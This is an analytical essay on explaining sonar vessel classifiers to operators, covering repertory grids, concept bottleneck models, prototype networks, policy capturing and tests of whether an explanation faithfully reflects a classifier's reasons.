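In a 2021 study, McCabe and Baber used the repertory grid to compare how sonar analysts and experienced sound engineers process what they hear and see. Participants described aural and visual features of hydrophone recordings. The researchers used the resulting constructs and concepts to infer each group's frames, then based the design of VINAS on the concepts.

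Sound engineers are a good comparison group for the analysts because they also listen for a living but have no training in recognising ships. If both groups distinguish bright sounds from muffled ones, that construct probably comes from skilled listening in general. If only the analysts distinguish a laboured beat from an easy one, that construct is more likely to come from knowing what a vessel is doing. (Both examples are invented.) An expert-based explanation needs the second kind of construct, because even a perfect description of the sound may not help anyone tell a trawler from a merchant ship.

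A difference between the groups would not by itself show its cause. Analysts and engineers have learned different vocabularies, so they might hear the same thing and call it by different names. Researchers can check this by asking both groups to rate new recordings on the same scales. If the ratings agree, the groups differed largely in the words they used.

A grid can also capture only part of a frame. A row of ratings can record a merchant ship's regular beat, but not the expert's expectation that the ship will hold its course. In her thesis, McCabe addressed part of this gap with the critical decision method, interviewing experts about how they deal with uncertain information when they classify contacts on broadband sonar. The two methods complement each other because the interviews can reveal when a feature is unreliable, while the grid can show what the feature distinguishes.

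McCabe's thesis also extends the comparison beyond sound engineers to novices and other members of the submarine's crew. The crew matters because people other than the analyst act on a label. In the Karen accident, the command team decided what to do about the contact. A commanding officer who reads an explanation may never have worked as a sonar analyst.

*The use of the repertory grid as a technique* compares trainee teachers with experienced psychologists on the psychology of teaching and learning. Both groups' constructs fell into the same six themes, but the groups differed significantly in how many constructs they produced and how these were spread across the themes. If sonar experts and novices differ in the same way, a novice may understand every word on a display that uses experts' terms without knowing which matters most for a given contact. The display would then have to show each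 feature's importance as well as its name.

Grid studies of designed sound suggest something similar. McGregor and Turner had found little or no evidence on whether listeners hear what a sound designer intended, so they investigated this in *Soundscapes and Repertory Grids*. McGregor and Cunningham (2015) later studied radio drama and short musical logos in *Comparative Evaluation of Radio and Audio Logo Sound Designs*, and found strong matches between designers and listeners on a number of constructs. People without special training can apparently use some of the same distinctions as professionals. But this may not hold for sounds like a trawler's propeller noise, which, unlike radio sounds, are not designed for the public to understand.

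### Can experts report how they classify?

All these methods depend on what people say, and people may know things they cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. For example, a person can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

In a well-known 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements, and instead give reasons that seem plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

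Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only read about an experiment often guessed the same reasons that participants gave. This suggests that the participants were drawing on common beliefs about what affects a choice rather than observing their own minds. A sonar analyst might similarly mention a regular beat because merchant ships are supposed to have one, when they had actually identified the ship by a faint pump noise. The display would then include the beat as a construct, and users might trust it because it came from an expert.

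Putting a perception into words may interfere with it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In an experiment that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, participants watched a film of a bank robbery. Of those who then wrote a description of the robber, 38 per cent picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64 per cent of those who did something else. When many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, writing a description lowered the share who identified him by about 16 percentage points if people wrote it just before seeing the photographs, but by only about 4 points if they wrote it 20 minutes earlier.

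The effect may be smaller for trained analysts. In 1996, Joseph Melcher and Schooler found that describing a wine harmed the memory of it in regular drinkers without training, but not in experts. Unlike the experts, the regular drinkers could taste differences they had no words for. Sonar analysts have a professional vocabulary too, although it may not cover everything they can hear. A cautious interviewer would let them classify each recording before asking them to describe it.

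Defenders of the repertory grid can reply to Nisbett and Wilson that the method doesn't require analysts to report what caused their decisions. Analysts compare sounds as they hear them and say how they differ, so they are describing the sounds rather than their own mental processes. Other people can also check these descriptions. If a second analyst sorts new recordings by regularity of beat and gets much the same order as the first, the construct describes something both can hear, regardless of what either believes about their own reasoning.

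This is a good defence of the constructs as descriptions of sound, but it does not show that experts rely on them. The analyst in the worked example can hear that one recording is brighter than another, but would be unwise to classify them by brightness. Researchers could find out what an analyst uses, without asking for an explanation, by changing one feature of a recording and seeing whether the analyst's label changes. For example, they could make a trawler's beat more regular.

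A construct can be useful on a display if the analysts apply it reliably, even if it played little part in their own decisions. Also using the constructs to decide what information the classifier should use is risky, because it assumes the experts were right about what makes them accurate.

Listeners can also compare sounds without describing them. *Perceptual Feature Identification for Active Sonar Echoes* (2006) describes an experiment with active sonar, which sends out a pulse and picks up the echo. Listeners judged how similar the echoes were, and the researchers used these judgements to find features for automatic classification, some of them new. This method can pick up distinctions that listeners have never named. The system cannot describe an unnamed feature in a sentence on the display, but it could play two archived recordings that differ mainly in that feature and let the operator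 decide which one the new contact resembles.

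## Turning experts' constructs into an explanation

"Regular to irregular beat" starts as an analyst's description of three recordings. To turn it into a reason on a display, a designer has to select it from the analyst's constructs, define it as something a program can measure, link it to the classifier, decide how to show it, and test the display with operators. Each step loses some of what the analyst knew. Linking it to the classifier is the hardest step, because it determines whether the display shows the classifier's reasons or only describes the sound.

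### Choosing constructs and measuring them

A designer would normally keep the constructs that separate the classes and drop the rest, which in the invented grid of four recordings means keeping the beat and dropping brightness. But brightness helps an analyst decide how much the absence of gear noise should count against a contact being a trawler. Seawater absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so a muffled contact may be far away, and its gear noise may have faded before it reached the hydrophones. A designer who judges constructs one at a time will lose this kind of knowledge, but can recover some of it by testing them in combination.

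The program then needs a definition. For the beat, it could time the gaps between strokes and divide their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50 seconds vary by about 3 per cent, while gaps of 0.50, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.55 seconds vary by about 15 per cent. But an analyst might also call a beat irregular when the timing is even and every third stroke is louder, and this formula would not detect that.

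Training a program on analysts' ratings requires no formula but takes many hours of listening. If two analysts each rate 1,000 recordings on six constructs, at ten seconds a rating, they need about 33 hours in total. Averaging their ratings also hides disagreement. A recording that one analyst rates 1 and the other rates 5 averages 3, the same as a recording that both rate 3.

Some constructs may have no simple physical counterpart. In the late 1950s, the psychologist L. N. Solomon had listeners rate sonar sounds on two-ended scales, much like Kelly's constructs, and compared the ratings with the sound energy in eight frequency bands. About one correlation in five was statistically significant, compared with the one in 20 expected by chance. Sounds rated as heavy had most of their energy between 150 and 1,200 hertz, and light sounds had theirs in the highest band. But judgements such as clarity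 or relaxation correlated with almost none of the bands. Eight bands describe a sound only crudely, so clarity may still be measurable, but a designer shouldn't assume it is.

Later work used richer measurements. *Automatic classification of impulsive-source active sonar echoes using perceptual signal features* draws on research on musical sound. It uses features such as an echo's duration and how quickly it rises and fades in each frequency band, and reports that these can classify echoes successfully. Kubicek (2023), in *Active sonar automatic target recognition using explainable artificial intelligence*, started from the physics of how sound scatters off a target. Physical features can make a classifier easier for its designers to understand without giving an analyst a familiar reason for its decisions, because the analyst may never have heard those features as separate qualities.

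### Finding constructs inside a trained network

The classifier often exists before anyone interviews an analyst. A deep learning network turns a recording into thousands of unnamed internal values, and the designer has to find out whether any pattern among them corresponds to an irregular beat.

One method uses concept vectors. The designer collects recordings with an irregular beat and recordings without one, runs both sets through the network, and notes the values in one of its layers. A simple program finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of values. The concept vector v is the direction that crosses this boundary at right angles, towards the irregular recordings. The next calculation is:

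sensitivity = g · v

The gradient g shows how much the network's score for "fishing vessel" would change if each internal value rose slightly. Suppose a layer has only two values, v is (0.8, 0.6), and g for a new contact is (0.5, −0.2). The sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. Because it is positive, a small push towards "irregular beat" would raise the score for "fishing vessel".

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the best-known version of the method, calculates the fraction of examples in a class for which the sensitivity is positive. If it is positive for 90 of 100 recordings of fishing vessels, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on the direction of each effect, not its size. A crew could use it before sailing to learn what the classifier generally responds to, but an operator needs the sensitivity for the contact in question.

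Even that figure can mislead, because it describes what would happen if the beat became more irregular, not whether this contact's beat is irregular. The vector also depends on the recordings used to derive it. If most of the irregular examples came from shallow water full of snapping shrimp, the vector may point partly towards shrimp noise.

Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues add in *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents* that someone has to label the examples by hand, and that people may choose the wrong concepts. TCAV can test only the concepts they choose. Other methods look for concepts automatically, for instance by cutting images into segments and grouping those that the network treats alike. These methods can find patterns nobody thought of, but people may not be able to interpret them. In sonar, one such group might be hum from a particular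 hydrophone. An engineer would find this useful, but no analyst would have a construct for it.

Concept vectors also require access to the network's internal values, which a navy may not have if it bought the classifier from a company that keeps them secret. Stramandinoli and colleagues faced this problem with systems that recognise aircraft in satellite images. They used a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first and that researchers can inspect. To make it, they retrained part of a network that had already learned from everyday photographs, teaching it to count aircraft engines, from none to four, using a collection containing 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft. They then made saliency maps of the images it classified.

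Some maps highlighted the wings, tail and engines, as hoped. Others highlighted a single wing, irrelevant features, or the edge of the image, where there was almost no aircraft. A similar surrogate for counting tail fins did not seem to work at all.

The researchers proposed imitating an existing classifier, but the surrogate in their prototype learned from the collection's own labels. Its maps therefore show how one network counts engines, and a different network could reach the same count in another way. Training on the original classifier's outputs would be better but not sufficient. Suppose that classifier is right on 90 images out of 100 and the surrogate agrees with it on 92. All eight disagreements could fall among the classifier's ten errors. The surrogate would then reproduce only two of the mistakes that the operator most needs to understand.

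Stramandinoli and colleagues propose semantic alignment, which would turn highlighted regions into words by connecting the network to a store of human knowledge. One such store is a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts. A graph for sonar might record that trawlers tow nets, that nets slow a boat, and that a slowed boat needs a fast-turning propeller to make headway. If a detector found gear noise, the system could follow the links and explain why the noise suggests a trawler. At present, an expert has to choose which part of the graph applies. The links would also be true of trawlers whether or not the classifier had used them, so they could make its reasoning look better than it was. Stramandinoli and colleagues argue that experts prefer explanations in concepts to highlighted pixels, but they had not tested their proposal with operators.

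Research on underwater sound has mostly used saliency maps. Xu, Jia and Qin (2025), in *Explainable underwater target recognition models*, cite an assessment by Feng and colleagues that the field is still at an early stage, and that such maps show where a network responds but rarely the acoustic reason. In the study in their review that comes closest to an analyst's constructs, Zhu and colleagues gave different frequency ranges to different networks. The maps showed the low-frequency networks responding to steady tones from the turning propeller, and the high-frequency ones to the broad hiss of bubbles collapsing around its blades. An analyst would know both sounds, but researchers who understood ship noise had to identify them on the maps. An operator on watch would need the display to label them.

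### Building the constructs into the classifier

A designer who is free to build a new classifier can make it use the constructs. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each construct from the recording, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named the design in 2020, tried it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds and found it could come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

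In an invented example, a bottleneck has to choose between a fishing vessel and a merchant ship. Its first stage scores three constructs from 0 to 1. The second multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a fixed starting value (the bias), and converts the total z into a probability:

P(fishing vessel) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z))

Irregular beats and gear noise are evidence that the vessel is a fishing vessel, while a steady low tone, which might come from a large ship's engine, is evidence that it isn't.

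| | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after correcting the tone to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular beat | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Steady low tone | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| Gear noise | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total (z)** | | | **1.3** | **−0.8** |
| **Probability of fishing vessel** | | | **0.79** | **0.31** |

The classifier first gives a 79 per cent chance of a fishing vessel. An operator listens, hears the low tone clearly, and raises its score from 0.2 to 0.9. The second stage then lowers the probability of a fishing vessel to 31 per cent and changes the label to merchant ship. With the other scores unchanged, the label changes once the tone's score passes 0.63.

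This is an advantage over a list of reasons that the operator can only accept or reject. The operator can correct the one construct the classifier got wrong and leave the rest of the calculation alone. Concept vectors don't allow this, because they describe a network that was not built to take a construct as an input.

But the correction is right only if the tone comes from the contact. If it comes from a cargo ship on nearly the same bearing, the operator has just changed the classification of a trawler to a merchant ship. The same control can also move the result the other way. If the first stage had picked up the cargo ship's tone and scored it 0.9, and the cargo ship had drowned out the gear noise and reduced its score to 0.05, the classifier would have given a fishing vessel a probability of only 21 per cent. An operator who knew where the tone came from could put the tone's score back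 to 0.2, which would raise the probability to 68 per cent. The model cannot determine which operator is right. A command team that hopes for a merchant ship, as the Karen's investigators suspected, could also adjust the scores until the classifier reported one, so the display should show the original result beside the corrected one.

A bottleneck loses whatever the constructs leave out. Two contacts with the same three scores always get the same label, even if one has a faint pump noise that any experienced analyst would recognise. The designer can add a construct for the pump, but only after someone has mentioned it and labelled enough recordings, and each new construct makes the display longer. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem researchers call concept leakage, so when an operator reads "irregular beat, 0.9", the score may reflect more than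 the beat.

### Pointing to a stored case

Prototype networks don't need named features. The network stores examples, or parts of examples, from its training data, measures how similar a new input is to each, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each class. Chaofan Chen and colleagues popularised the design in 2019 with a network that matched parts of a bird in one photograph to parts of birds in others. A sonar version could play the analyst a few seconds of the new contact, followed by the stored sound that most affected the contact's label.

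Showing the closest stored recording suits patterns that analysts recognise as a whole but can't describe. However, it doesn't explain why the two recordings are alike. The designer could attach analysts' ratings to each stored recording, so that the display reads "closest match: coastal freighter, similar beat, different brightness". But the ratings describe how the recordings sound to people, and the network may have matched them on something else.

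The designer can check this before the system goes to sea. A hundred stored recordings make 4,950 pairs, and for each pair the designer can compare the similarity computed by the network with the difference in the analysts' ratings. If two recordings with a similar beat are typically no closer in the network than any other two, the display should not give the beat as a reason.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a prototype-based model with ten sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The sonographers' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days when they saw the model's prediction. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. Some participants did worse with the explanation than without it, even though they were professionals working with familiar images and could compare cases.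 Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and estimating an age is a different task from choosing a class.

The way a display presents stored cases also matters. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed 33 participants examples behind a classifier's recommendation, either as images or as circular charts of their features, arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph. All the versions raised trust in the classifier, by different amounts. With explanations, participants and the classifier together made better decisions than either did alone. The researchers warned that hard-to-follow explanations could lead people to trust the classifier too much or too little. A sonar display could show a chart beside each recording, with one segment for each construct, so that an analyst short of time could glance at it and listen only if something looked odd.

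### Learning the expert's own policy

The designs so far explain a classifier that learned to recognise vessels. A program can instead learn to reproduce the expert's decisions, which researchers call policy capturing. The program receives many cases, each described by a set of features and labelled by the expert, and fits a model that predicts the expert's label for a new case.

Lafond, Tremblay and Banbury (2013), in *Cognitive shadow*, proposed using such a model as a personal assistant that stays in the background and warns the expert when a decision departs from what that expert would usually do. Thales has since developed the idea into a system with the same name. In February 2026, Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* reported that Canada's defence research agency was considering the system. According to *Human Autonomy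 Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, it can offer a recommendation in advance as well as a correction afterwards, and it updates its model from the user's feedback.

The form of the model determines what the expert can read from it. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, as the second stage of the bottleneck does. A decision tree applies a series of tests, so gear noise might matter only when the water is quiet. A tree can therefore express an exception in a form an analyst would recognise, which is hard to do with weights. In *Linear Versus Non-Linear Policy Capturing in a Dynamic Classification Task*, Lafond, Roberge-Valliere and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of model described and predicted individuals' classifications in a simulated naval air-defence task.

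A program that copies an expert's rules could help the expert, because people apply their own rules inconsistently. Suppose an analyst follows a rule that gives the right label for 170 contacts out of 200, but departs from it one time in ten when tired or distracted. If that happens throughout the 200 contacts, the analyst gets 17 of those 170 wrong and, by luck, three of the other 30 right, for a total of 156. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would get 170.

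As a warning system, the program would flag all 20 departures from the rule, 17 of which were real mistakes. But the analyst made 44 mistakes altogether. The other 27 came from following the rule, so the program would have given the same wrong answers and flagged none of them.

The latest study of the system, *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, gives some reason to worry about this. It analysed the results of 35 people, mostly students, who sorted simulated vessels into friendly, uncertain and suspect. Each vessel had seven features, and participants were supposed to count the warning signs. Up to two meant friendly, three or four uncertain, and five or more suspect. Each 12-minute scenario had 30 vessels, whose features changed twice.

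On average, participants classified about 81 per cent of vessels correctly, but they tended to choose a less threatening class than the rule required. As a result, they recognised at least 95 per cent of the friendly vessels in every scenario but only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ones. The researchers collected these results partly to train Cognitive Shadow, which none of the participants had used. A program trained on such answers could learn to require six warning signs instead of five, and its answers would then appear to confirm the same mistake by the next operator.

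The participants were also following a rule they had just been taught, so the study doesn't test how well expertise can be captured. In later phases, the researchers plan to show people the system's recommendations, then add a confidence value from a second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong. The second model could detect the leaning towards safe answers if it is trained on the true classes. If it is trained only on people's choices, it will find the cases where people are unpredictable, which may not be the cases where they are wrong.

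A captured policy accurately explains a label only when the policy itself produced the label. If a separate deep learning network classified the contact, the policy model shows what the expert would probably have said. This can still be useful, because a disagreement between the network and the policy model is a good reason to listen again, but the display must not present the expert's usual reasons as the network's.

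### From scores to a screen

Once the constructs and the classifier are linked, the display still has to present the numbers in a form an operator can take in quickly. For the bottleneck example, the natural explanation is "Fishing vessel, because the beat is irregular and there is gear noise". This names the two constructs that favour the label but leaves out the steady low tone, even though the tone has the largest weight and correcting it was enough to change the answer. An operator who read only that sentence would check the beat and the gear noise but have no reason to listen for the tone.

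The explanation "Irregular beat, gear noise; would change to merchant ship if there is a steady low tone" takes a few more words and directs the operator to the right check. Software can produce such explanations by changing one score at a time until the label changes. Stramandinoli and colleagues describe a similar method for pictures, which generates an altered image that the classifier would label differently. A sonar display could replay the recording with the tone added, and the analyst could judge which version was closer to the contact.

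A verbal label also leaves the meaning of a score unclear. "Gear noise, 0.6" could mean that the gear noise is moderate, or that the program is 60 per cent sure there is any. The operator needs to know which, because moderate noise is evidence of a trawler, while possible noise is a reason to keep listening. The designer chose the meaning when defining the construct, but the operator can't recover it from the number. If analysts rated how strong the noise was, the display should use words for strength. If they marked it only as present or absent, "possible gear noise" would be more accurate.

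Each construct has two ends, such as "regular" and "irregular" for a beat, and a display that names only one makes a weak score look stronger. The label "irregular beat" looks the same whether a contact scores 0.55 or 0.95. A short line between the two ends, with a mark for the contact's score, would show the difference and take up little more space.

### VINAS and its two experiments

VINAS presents a classifier's decision in the constructs from the grids described earlier. In her thesis, McCabe first reviewed research on trust and on how submarine crews work with their equipment, and used it to draw up requirements for recommendations that people could trust. The display's stated purpose is to encourage appropriate trust.

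The purpose of VINAS seems to have shifted. In 2021, McCabe and Baber presented it as an aid to classifying contacts, while the thesis presents it as an explanation of a classifier. An aid can succeed by drawing attention to a useful sound, even if the label beside it comes from an unrelated network. To explain the classifier, VINAS needs one of the links described above or an equivalent, and McCabe's abstract doesn't specify one.

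McCabe evaluated the display in two experiments and reports that it increased performance and trust when people classified contacts with the help of an autonomous classifier. This is the most direct evidence for the approach, because the display, the vocabulary and the task all came from sonar. But it is hard to give it much weight, because it is McCabe's own summary and leaves out sample sizes, conditions and effect sizes. It would matter, for example, whether the comparison group saw only a label or a label with a confidence figure, and whether the participants were the analysts whose terms the display uses or people new to sonar.

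The summary also omits how often the classifier was wrong during the trials, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was calibrated. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier in the earlier example got 90 of the 100 contacts right instead of 80, and that the operator's own accuracy was still 60 per cent.

| | Without the display | With a display that persuades | With a display that discriminates |
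|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 90) | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 10) | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Correct in total | 85.6 | 90 | 91.4 |

Both displays improve performance, and participants would probably report more trust in the classifier with either, although with the first they have stopped checking its decisions. A finding that performance and trust increased therefore doesn't distinguish the two displays. If the classifier made no errors in the trials, even complete trust would have looked like good judgement.

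McCabe's stated aim was calibration, so the experiments may have measured it. The most informative trials would resemble the Karen accident, with a trawler whose gear is inaudible, labelled "merchant vessel" with high confidence, and a display that lists the silence as a reason. If operators with VINAS accepted fewer of these wrong labels and more correct ones than operators without it, the added trust would be the kind McCabe intended.

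## Whether the explanation gives the classifier's real reasons

A display that describes a contact correctly is still unfaithful if it gives the wrong reason for the classifier's label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to judge an explanation's faithfulness separately from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. If engineers train a program to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote, its sentences will sound like a person's reasons, but nothing ensures that they describe how the classifier made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation beside it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation, because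 the judge's belief has legal consequences.

### The missing premise

The argument for expert-based explanation is that operators can judge only reasons they understand, and they understand experts' constructs. A display that states the classifier's reasons in those constructs should therefore let operators catch its errors.

Using an explanation to judge a label assumes that the stated constructs caused the label. If a classifier reports "fishing vessel, because the beat is irregular", an analyst can check the beat by listening, but nothing in the recording shows whether the classifier used it. An operator who knows that the beat is unreliable today can discount the label if the classifier relied on the beat. If the classifier didn't, that knowledge doesn't help explain its error, and an operator who approves of the stated reason will trust the classifier for a skill it may not have.

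### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Suppose engineers recorded all their fishing vessels near a harbour, where a pump hummed in the background, and all their merchant ships at a quiet site offshore. They train two classifiers on these recordings. One learns to separate the classes by propeller rhythm, and the other by the pump's hum. A separate program measures the propeller rhythm, and the display uses that measurement to explain both classifiers' labels.

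| Contact | Label from propeller rhythm | Label from background noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing vessel near the pump | Fishing vessel | Fishing vessel |
| Merchant ship offshore | Merchant ship | Merchant ship |
| Fishing vessel offshore | Fishing vessel | Merchant ship |
| Merchant ship near the pump | Merchant ship | Fishing vessel |

If the engineers test the classifiers on more recordings from the same sites, every contact falls in the top two rows. Both classifiers label them all correctly, and both displays show the same true statements about the beat. The classifiers differ when a fishing vessel works offshore and the background classifier labels it a merchant ship, which is the dangerous mistake for a submarine. A display that searches for constructs to fit the label will probably still find one, such as the absence of gear noise.

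The pump's hum is a shortcut feature, which accompanies a class in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Sonar recordings can contain many shortcuts because a hydrophone stays in one place and a ship sounds much the same from one minute to the next. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers divide recordings between training and testing. Many divide them at random, so the same ship, or neighbouring seconds of the same background, can appear in both sets. The paper compares this with a stricter division that keeps each ship's recordings together and groups background recordings by day. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network on three collections of recordings.

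| Collection | Random division | Strict division |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip (4 classes) | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD (5 classes) | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip (5 classes) | 82.6% | 66.5% |

On VTUAD, more than half of the network's apparent accuracy disappeared when the test data no longer included ships and days from the training data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from background noise, because a network can also memorise individual ships. But recording conditions do seem to matter. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) reports that some vessel classifiers are nearly perfect when training and test recordings share the same conditions, but that their performance collapses when the conditions change.

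A caption in analysts' terms would hide either kind of shortcut. A network might recognise one freighter by the whine of a worn bearing, while the display gives "steady low tone" as the reason. Engineers can make such shortcuts less useful by recording more vessels. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about one point for doubling the hours of audio.

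### Testing an explanation against the classifier

Asking analysts whether a reason is good measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, since people who understood the model would not need the explanation. They would also exclude the correct labels, because a faithful explanation of a wrong label may look wrong, and a test that rewards sensible reasons would give it a lower score.

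Researchers can instead compare the explanation with what the classifier does. If the reasons come from a surrogate model, researchers can count how often the surrogate gives the same label as the classifier. Suppose that, out of 1,000 contacts, a surrogate agrees with a classifier on 950 and the classifier is wrong on 100.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agrees | 890 | 60 | 950 |
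| Surrogate disagrees | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | **900** | **100** | **1,000** |

The surrogate agrees with the classifier on 95 per cent of all contacts. It agrees on 98.9 per cent of the contacts the classifier labelled correctly, but on only 60 per cent of those it got wrong. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always gave the true class would agree with this classifier 90 per cent of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. On 40 of the errors, the surrogate chose a different label, so its reasons cannot explain the label the classifier gave.

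The disagreements are still useful as a warning. The classifier is wrong on 40 of the 50 contacts where the two models differ. A display that withheld the explanation in those cases and prompted the operator to listen again would flag 40 of the 100 errors and raise ten false alarms. The operator would still see an explanation for each of the other 60 errors.

Measuring an explanation's faithfulness by agreement assumes that models with the same outputs reach them in the same way. The rhythm and background classifiers are a counterexample, because they agree on every recording from the original two sites even though one uses rhythm and the other uses the background. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic another model's decisions while giving different explanations.

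A more direct test changes the recording and watches the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which researchers can calculate as follows:

comprehensiveness = score for the full recording − score without the feature

sufficiency = score for the full recording − score with the feature alone

If a feature drove the output, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero. The table shows an example for a fishing vessel near the pump, with invented scores for "fishing vessel".

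| Version of the recording | Rhythm classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same recording with the beat made regular | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Irregular beat alone, over neutral noise | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The irregular beat has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.05 for the rhythm classifier, compared with 0.02 and 0.70 for the background classifier. The explanation "because the beat is irregular" is therefore faithful to the rhythm classifier but false for the background classifier. The test showed this without any recordings from a new site.

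The test can also mislead. An edited recording may sound unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the editing itself. Researchers can check for this by making the same kind of edit to a feature that should not matter. Conversely, if a classifier accepts either an irregular beat or gear noise as enough, removing one at a time changes little, and researchers could wrongly conclude that it uses neither. They have to remove both together to find out.

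In the master's dissertation *Can we trust this prediction?*, Van Looy (2025) applied three explanation methods to two networks that distinguished mine-like objects from other objects in side-scan sonar images of the seabed. Van Looy evaluated the explanations with insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove parts of an image in order of the importance the explanation assigns them. All three methods gave more faithful explanations for the more accurate network. The study used only 20 selected images, but it suggests that a designer should repeat the tests whenever the classifier changes.

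An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it is unlikely to pass every test. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and to find out for which tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use. For example, a sonar display might give the beat as a reason in quiet water, where tests support it, and leave it out near busy harbours.

### Extra information in the construct scores

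A concept bottleneck predicts the label only from its construct scores, but this doesn't guarantee the missing premise, because the scores can carry extra information, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a bottleneck gives an irregular beat a score of 0.8 when the pump is silent and 0.9 when it is humming. An operator would read both scores as "irregular", but the second stage could use a threshold of 0.85 and classify the contact by whether the pump is humming.

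In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained the first stage to score two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and then trained the second stage to decide from those scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts was always "no". Odd and even digits were equally common, so a guess would be right half the time, but the model was right 69 per cent of the time.

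It could do this because such a score reflects how close an image is to counting as a 4. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores carry some information about digits that are neither 4 nor 5. The result also shows that a construct can seem important to a classifier even when it is unrelated to the classes.

In another experiment, three independent quantities could each be positive or negative, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues used a bottleneck with scores for only two of them. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise, the third does. The true signs of the two scored quantities therefore give an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half.) The bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information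 about the third quantity.

Several obvious remedies do not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first stage separately with the digits, without using the final task, and leakage still occurred. Adding a spare, unnamed score for the missing quantity did not help either, because the score did not reliably capture that quantity. They also tried making the scores uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores can still carry information about each other.

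Passing on only "present" or "absent" works better. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent on data where the concepts were uninformative. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, regard such a bottleneck as free of leakage by definition, provided engineers train its two stages independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features could capture a good deal about the data. Ten such features have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to single out many individual recordings. The operator also loses detail, because a slightly irregular beat and a very irregular one get the same answer.

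Leakage often occurs because the constructs leave out information the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade will change the recommendation in a way that has nothing to do with grade.

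*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because experts can rarely name every relevant feature and people won't use an inaccurate model. On a bird-classification task with 22 named features, a bottleneck confined to those features was right 48 per cent of the time. A version with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73 per cent of the time and scored the named features almost as accurately. On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched between the two models.

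This is good evidence that the two models use the named features in much the same way, but not that the names explain most of what the more accurate model does. Many small weights on 500 unnamed values can together outweigh five large ones, and the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy came from information that the explanation leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and considers them useful anyway. A sonar display could show this with a line for the part of the score that the named constructs do not account for.

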